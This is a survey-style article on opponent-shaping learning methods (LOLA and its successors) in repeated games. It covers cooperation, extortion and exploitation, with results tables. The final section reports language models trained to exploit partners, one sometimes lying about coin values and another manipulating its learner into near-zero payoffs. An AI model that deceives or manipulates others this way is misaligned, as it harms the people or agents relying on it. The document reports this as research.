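Ordinary policy gradient methods already do this for first derivatives. They average, over many games, the reward multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the moves that led to it. Foerster and colleagues extended the method to the second derivative. Each reward that the partner receives at time t is multiplied by two sums over the moves up to t, one for each player, and the average over games estimates the influence that agent 1 has on the partner's gradient:

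∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ ≈ average of Σₜ γᵗ r₂,ₜ · (Σ ∇ log π₁) (Σ ∇ log π₂)ᵀ

In this formula, γ is the discount factor, r₂,ₜ is the partner's reward at time t, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two policies assigned to the moves played. The agent needs no model of how the game works, whereas the original amTFT has to simulate the game.

The estimate is noisy, however, and the experiments used batches of 4,000 games for each update. *DiCE* (2018) introduces a general way to estimate higher derivatives from samples, and uses it in a new version of LOLA that works with much smaller batches. This version simulates the partner's update and differentiates through it directly instead of using a Taylor expansion, so an agent can also look several updates ahead. With batches of 64 games, it learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while the original LOLA didn't learn stably.

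So far, agent 1 has had access to its partner's parameters, which a real partner might not reveal. Foerster and colleagues address this with opponent modelling, in which agent 1 watches the partner play, finds the parameters that make the observed actions most likely, and uses this estimate in place of θ₂. With neural networks, agent 1 can't recover the true parameters, because networks with different weights can behave identically. This is a problem because LOLA can make different updates for two models of the partner that behave identically, as Zhao, Grosse and colleagues point out in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022).

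### Two repeated games

Foerster and colleagues first tried LOLA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.96. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Both agents kept their policies fixed during each batch of games and updated them between batches.

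They also tried matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match, and loses a point if they don't. The players have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Each row of the table gives averages over 50 training runs for two agents of the same kind.

| Learners | Tit-for-tat, prisoner's dilemma | Reward per step, prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium play, matching pennies |
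|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Naive, policy gradient | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, policy gradient | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

With exact gradients, LOLA agents received rewards close to −1, the reward for full cooperation, while naive learners received almost exactly −2, the reward for mutual defection. Estimated gradients made LOLA less reliable, raising the standard deviation of its reward from 0.19 to 0.34, although most runs still led to cooperation.

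The rewards are a better measure of cooperation than the tit-for-tat percentages. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average reward would have been about −1.8. The percentage probably reflects how closely the final policies resemble tit-for-tat, and even a policy that always defects matches tit-for-tat after the partner defects.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, reports that LOLA's rediscovery of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers. The example above helps explain the result, since reciprocity is the only kind of cooperation that LOLA's extra term rewards there.

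In matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, LOLA led to the equilibrium, while naive learners kept responding to each other by moving from one predictable strategy to another. This result helps rule out a simple bias towards being nice. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting a predictable partner will raise its reward now but make the agent itself easier to exploit after the partner's next update.

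### The Coin Game

The Coin Game is a harder test because the agents have to learn from what they see on the board. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier steps, and changed the game so that a new coin appears as soon as a player takes the current one.

Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, compared with about 60% for LOLA agents with opponent modelling.

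These percentages overstate how well the agents cooperated, because an agent that ignores colour already gets 50%. The pair gains 1 point when a coin goes to the right player and loses 1 when it goes to the wrong one, so if a share p goes to the right player, the pair earns an average of 2p − 1 points per coin. That is 0.6 points at 80% and 0.2 at 60%, out of a possible 1. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters achieved a little over half of the possible gain from cooperation, and those that had to estimate them achieved only a fifth. OpenAI's post also lists instability under opponent modelling and the need for memory and computation among the method's drawbacks.

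### Does it pay to use LOLA?

Foerster and colleagues examined whether a partner could exploit LOLA, and whether each side would need an ever more elaborate version to keep up with the other. Using exact gradients in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they paired different learning rules, including "second-order" LOLA, which assumes that its partner is an ordinary LOLA agent instead of a naive learner.

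| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning whichever of the two its partner uses. Against a naive learner it gets −1.28 instead of −1.99, and against a LOLA agent −1.04 instead of −1.54. The selfish choice of learning rule therefore also leads to the best joint result, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. Second-order LOLA brings no further gain, since an agent using it against ordinary LOLA gets −1.17, which is worse than the −1.04 it would get with ordinary LOLA.

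In the second row, a naive learner benefits from having a LOLA partner, since its reward rises from −1.99 to −1.54, but the LOLA agent benefits more. The LOLA rule is designed to maximize the reward of the agent that uses it, and equal shares are best for that agent only when its partner can retaliate.

These results come from one game and one learning rate, and cover only partners that learn by following gradients. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a policy that exploits a LOLA learner by using global search, which tries very different strategies instead of gradually improving one. They expect such a policy to exist unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium among learning rules, which they hadn't proved. They also note that computation grows with the square of the number of agents, because each agent has to account for the learning of all the others.

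### What the two papers say about each other

Foerster and colleagues consider Lerer and Peysakhovich's work the closest to their own, but object that its reciprocity is "directly coded into the algorithm" and doesn't emerge from learning. OpenAI likewise advertises LOLA in its post as working without hand-crafted rules.

In amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich specify that the agent should cooperate, what cooperating means (maximising the total reward), and when and for how long to punish. LOLA's designers specify none of this, and matching pennies shows that their learning rule has no built-in preference for cooperation. But they do give their agents a memory of the last round, a fixed belief about how the partner learns, and a step size η that can determine whether reciprocity develops at all.

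Researchers can use LOLA to study whether selfish learners arrive at reciprocity by themselves, but they can't use an agent programmed to reciprocate. For someone who wants to deploy an agent that reliably cooperates, amTFT's hand-coded switch is more of an advantage, because a theorem shows when cheating doesn't benefit the partner. In 2017, LOLA was supported only by encouraging experiments.

Lerer and Peysakhovich reply that the two methods solve different problems. LOLA requires a partner that learns over a long interaction and knowledge of how that partner learns, while amTFT must work within a single game with an unfamiliar partner.

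The point about long interactions is the stronger of the two. A LOLA agent updates its policy only between batches of games, and in the original experiments a batch was 4,000 games. If the partner never learns, LOLA's extra term has no update to steer. As a partial answer, LOLA agents could train against each other in advance, as amTFT's policies do, and one of them could then play a stranger with its finished policy. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma that policy would often be tit-for-tat, which works well with strangers. It is much less certain that a policy trained this way would work with strangers in the Coin Game. Foerster and colleagues' agents learned to reciprocate with the partner they trained with, and an agent that has learned to recognise cooperation from one partner's habits may misread another's, which is what went wrong for grim trigger in Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament.

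*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, a later paper, also objects to methods that rely on "privileged access" to the other agent's learning algorithm. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists the same requirement among LOLA's limitations, along with noisy derivatives and a failure to look beyond the partner's next update. Opponent modelling doesn't remove the requirement, because it estimates only the partner's parameters. The agent must still assume a learning rule, and it needs the partner's rewards to compute V₂.

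LOLA can still work when its assumed learning rule is wrong. Two LOLA agents assume the wrong rule for each other, yet both earn −1.04, the best result in the table. Like LOLA, amTFT needs to know the partner's rewards, but it doesn't need to know how the partner learns.

Clifton and Riché (2020) draw a similar distinction between the two methods in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. They argue that choosing good policies in advance, as amTFT does, isn't enough if agents keep learning after deployment, because a partner can then also cheat through the way it learns.

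Clifton and Riché's own method, learning tit-for-tat, applies amTFT's approach to this problem. The agent learns a cooperative policy and a punishing one while it plays. After each episode, it runs a statistical test of whether the partner's actions fit those of an agent that is also learning to cooperate. If they don't, it punishes the partner for one episode. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, two such agents learned to cooperate fully. An agent paired with an "exploiter", which had access to the test and cheated whenever it expected to go unpunished, also learned to cooperate fully. But the method requires a rough model of cooperative learning and lets the players announce when they are punishing, so it too depends on some prior agreement between the designers.

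## When learning-aware agents cooperate, extort or fail

A LOLA agent maximises only its own reward, and it takes the larger share against a naive learner. Yet two LOLA agents usually cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trace both results to extortion, a strategy in which an agent makes cooperation its partner's best reply but keeps most of the gains for itself.

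### From extortion to cooperation

Extending the small example from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose agent 1 never cooperates after a defection (a = 0) and returns cooperation with probability r = 0.6, just above the 0.5 at which cooperating starts to benefit the partner. A partner that always cooperates then gets −1.8 per round, slightly more than the −2 from mutual defection. Agent 1 gets −0.6, better than the −1 from full mutual cooperation.

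When both agents play this way, neither keeps cooperating unless the other does, so they drift into defection and get −2 each. But each now faces a partner whose cooperation rises by 0.6 for each unit of its own. An agent that cooperates one unit more loses 1 directly and gains 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from its partner's response, so even a purely self-interested agent benefits from raising its unconditional cooperation. Once there is some cooperation to return, it also benefits from reciprocating more, and both agents move towards full cooperation.

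Meulemans and colleagues found the same sequence in simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). They trained a learning-aware agent to maximise its reward over a long series of games against a naive partner that learned between games. The agent learned to extort its partner, even if it had started out always defecting. When two such extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In those groups no agent saw a partner learn, so none could discover that reciprocity changes what a partner does later.

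A single LOLA update contains incentives both to extort and to cooperate. LOLA simulates a naive learner, which makes extortion attractive, but the simulation starts from the real partner's parameters. After a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, which is also trying to extort, and the best response to an extorter is to cooperate.

If this is right, looking too far ahead should destroy cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues tested this with the DiCE version of LOLA, which can simulate many updates by the partner. Two agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but their rewards fell as the number of steps grew. A policy trained with 20 steps extorted a fresh naive learner, so the low rewards came from two agents trying to extort each other rather than from unconditional defection. Adding the naive gradient, which responds to the partner's current policy,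 back into the update raised the rewards again. LOLA's short horizon, which critics often list as a weakness, therefore seems to be part of what makes cooperation between two LOLA agents possible.

### Cleaning the river

For larger games, Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). The agent has a recurrent network whose memory spans many consecutive games, and its training credits each action with rewards from later games as well as the current one. If an action changes what the partner learns, the effect appears in those later rewards, so the agent needs neither second derivatives nor access to the partner's parameters.

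Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a similar idea. It treats each whole game as one move in a longer game, in which an outer policy decides how the agent plays the next one. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the M-FOS update gives too much weight to the current game when partners learn from batches of games.

CleanUp-lite is a two-player version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup in which players can also zap each other. When paired with naive partners in this game, COALA-PG agents earned more than M-FOS agents did. They got those partners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. This was exploitation, but the naive partners also earned more than they did alongside M-FOS agents.

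When the training group included other learning-aware agents, pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than M-FOS pairs did. The explanation from the IPD therefore seems to also hold in a game where cooperation takes many coordinated moves, though the evidence is five training runs in one simplified environment.

### A game in which LOLA hurts both players

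LOLA can also leave both players worse off than naive learning would. Letcher and colleagues show this with the Tandem game, named after a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions. The riders push with forces x and y and try to minimise these losses:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Both suffer when the forces don't cancel, but each would like to pedal forwards. A naive learner's gradient is 2(x + y) − 2, so two naive learners stop at x + y = 1. The total loss, 2(x + y)² − 2(x + y), is then 0. (The lowest possible total is −0.5, at x + y = 0.5, so naive learners don't reach the best outcome either.)

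A LOLA agent also counts on its partner's reaction. For each unit that agent 1 adds to x, the partner's next naive step falls by 2η, where η is the partner's assumed step size. Each unit by which y falls saves agent 1 about 2(x + y). Pushing harder therefore appears to bring an extra saving of 4η(x + y), and the agent stops only when

2(x + y) − 2 = 4η(x + y), or x + y = 1/(1 − 2η)

With η = 0.1, two LOLA agents stop at x + y = 1.25, where the total loss is 0.625. Each pushes forward, predicting that the other will ease off, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. Their version of LOLA keeps the part of the gradient that Foerster and colleagues dropped. With it, the agents stop at x + y = 4/3, and the total loss rises to 8/9 (about 0.889).

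Their fix, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping part of the update by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks when shaping would oppose the update of an agent that only predicts its partner's next step, and it approaches zero as the players near a point where naive learners would stop. Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to stable points of this kind if it starts close to them and the learning rate is small enough. Its average loss in the Tandem game was 0, and it learned tit-for-tat in the IPD about as well as LOLA.

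However, a player has a selfish reason not to adopt the repair. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) found that two SOS learners do better in the Tandem game than two LOLA learners, but that a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner. LOLA is the better choice whichever rule the other player uses, so the choice of learning rule is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In Foerster and colleagues' IPD experiment, by contrast, the selfish choice of learning rule also gave the best joint result.

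### Wrong beliefs and awkward coordinates

Earlier work had suggested that LOLA agents are arrogant because each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. One way to correct this error is for each agent to assume that its partner uses LOLA, then that the partner assumes the same of it, and so on. But the updates may never converge. *COLA* proves that they keep growing in the Tandem game if the assumed learning rate is 1.

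Consistent LOLA, the method that paper introduced, instead trains two neural networks to produce the players' updates, until each update is the right response to the other. It converged at higher assumed learning rates than LOLA did. It was the only method tested that reliably reached an even split in a simple bargaining game, though only at a high learning rate. In the IPD, it came close to the best total payoff at a rate of 1.0, but every method ended in mutual defection at 0.03.

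The paper proves that two players with correct beliefs about each other's updates can still move away from x + y = 1, so consistency doesn't remove the arrogance. The fault therefore seems to lie in the attempt to steer the partner.

LOLA's results also depend on how a policy is parameterized. Zhao and colleagues applied a reversible change of coordinates to the five numbers that define a policy in the basic IPD, so the agents could still play the same strategies. LOLA then failed to find tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs. A gradient step follows the steepest direction in parameter space, and that direction depends on the coordinates. This could explain why LOLA often ends in defection when neural networks represent the policies.

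Proximal LOLA (POLA) measures the size of a step by how much the agent's behaviour changes. It searches for the policy with the highest return after the partner's response, minus a penalty for changing the action probabilities. Two networks that behave identically should then get the same update, although in practice the method only approximates this. In a 3 × 3 Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the highest cooperative score of one third of a point per step, while agents using the DiCE version of LOLA soon learned to take every coin. Zhao and colleagues caution that this result can't be compared directly with the original LOLA result. POLA's reliability requires many more simulated games per update.

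### Cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning

All these repairs keep LOLA's explicit model of how the partner learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation in the IPD without one. Its agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game, and each game lasts 100 rounds. An agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with random probabilities of cooperating, and it isn't told which kind of partner it faces. Under these conditions, both a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a new one built around predicting the course of the game led to cooperation.

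Because its partners vary, an agent has to work out during the game whom it is playing and adapt. This adaptation makes it open to extortion, like a naive learner, although it adapts within a game rather than between games. Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately. They trained an agent only against random strategies and froze its parameters. A second agent trained against the frozen one learned to extort it. When two such extorters then trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.

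Cooperation collapsed when Weis and colleagues trained the agents only against other learning agents, and when they told the agents at the start of each game who their partner was. An agent that knows its partner in advance doesn't need to adapt during play, so its partner has no adaptation to shape.

Agents using this approach adapt to an unidentified partner within a single game, as amTFT does, which partly answers Lerer and Peysakhovich's objection that LOLA needs a long interaction. But Weis and colleagues tested the approach only in the IPD, where every move is clearly either cooperation or defection.

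### A tournament of learning rules

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to act as a learning rule. In the matrix games, their rule, DUOS, takes an agent's own experience as input after each match and outputs how much to change the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. They trained the rule to maximise an agent's reward over 100 matches, mostly against copies of itself and naive learners, then entered it in tournaments with earlier methods.

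In the IPD tournament each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, with updates between matches. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points per round and mutual defection 1. DUOS came first with an average of 2.18, and LOLA with opponent modelling came second with 1.96. On a scale where the worst of the nine entrants scores 0 and the best scores 1, LOLA's result is 0.659. Even the top two averages were well below 3, so most pairings did not settle into cooperation.

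The table shows some of the entrants' scores against a naive learner and with copies of themselves, again on a scale from 0 to 1. SHAPER is a simplified M-FOS with a single recurrent network, and the POLA entrant is Lee and colleagues' adaptation with opponent modelling.

| Method | Its reward against a naive learner | The naive learner's reward | Score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.000 |
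| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 0.005 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 | 0.058 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 0.327 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.428 |

LOLA was the least exploitative of the five. Its naive partner earned nearly as much as it did, which fits the idea that a short horizon limits extortion. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, and they exploited them much more but did worse with copies of themselves. POLA's low score with a copy of itself contrasts with the steady cooperation Zhao and colleagues reported. Fifty matches may be too few for POLA to learn.

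By the end of its matches with a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of rounds, while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. When Lee and colleagues repeated these games with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match, the partner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The partner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS kept changing its policy. With a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. Self-interest doesn't fully explain that result, because Lee and colleagues gave each agent the average of both agents' rewards when training DUOS against copies.

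In the Coin Game, the learned rule turned into plain policy gradient because it could only multiply the usual update by a factor between −1 and 1, and the factor stayed close to 1. It ranked third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS, in a comparison that did not include LOLA.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce each method's published results before including it in their study, and two recent successors to LOLA failed this test. LOQA, which shapes a partner through estimates of the partner's Q-values, matched its paper's IPD result in one of three runs with the published settings and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. Its creators had not released code for the IPD or published their payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the experiment, and their reconstruction may have caused the failure. They also couldn't reproduce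 the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found in mixed groups, for which there was no released code either.

### Language models as players

There is better evidence for Advantage Alignment from language models, although it comes from a team that includes several of the method's creators. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used it to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary policy gradient reinforces each action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment reinforces the action at time t in proportion to

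A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · (discounted sum of A₁ before t)

Here A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the effect's strength. If agent 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive and the rule favours actions that help the partner; if it has done badly, the rule favours actions that hurt them. The agent thus reciprocates based on its own gains and losses, whereas amTFT's debit counts the partner's gains. Training requires the partner's advantages, but the trained model plays without them.

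In the IPD, with the moves renamed A and B to hide the game's identity, the trained models earned 2.96 points per round when playing each other. Models trained without the extra term earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, a harder game, two players exchange messages and then divide coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and neither knows at first who values the coins more. Pairs trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 per round, compared with 27.5 for selfishly trained pairs and 49.9 for those trained to maximise their joint reward. Against a selfish model, the jointly trained model earned 17.5 while its opponent earned 50.6. The Advantage Alignment model earned 26.2 and limited its selfish opponent to 30.0.

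Piche and colleagues then trained new selfish models against frozen partners. A model paired with OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about whose coins were worth more, while one paired with an Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate. The method is not yet dependable, as two of eight training runs ended in greedy play and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output.

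A language model can also learn to shape a partner for its own benefit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to Gemma-2-2B. The shaper sees a running count of past outcomes and updates once every five 20-round games, while its partner updates after every game. In the IPD, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point each, whereas a shaper earned 3.96 points and its partner earned 0.10.

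This goes beyond extortion, which leaves the partner at least slightly better off than mutual defection would. The partner here could have earned more by always defecting, but it had learned to cooperate with an agent that hardly ever cooperated in return. DUOS's naive partner also earned slightly less than the payoff for mutual defection, at 0.90.

The same shaping method helped both players when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, it raised each player's average reward from 1.30 to 3.96, because the shaper got its partner to hunt the stag. In a version of the IPD that gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, the partner earned 2.86 instead of 1.
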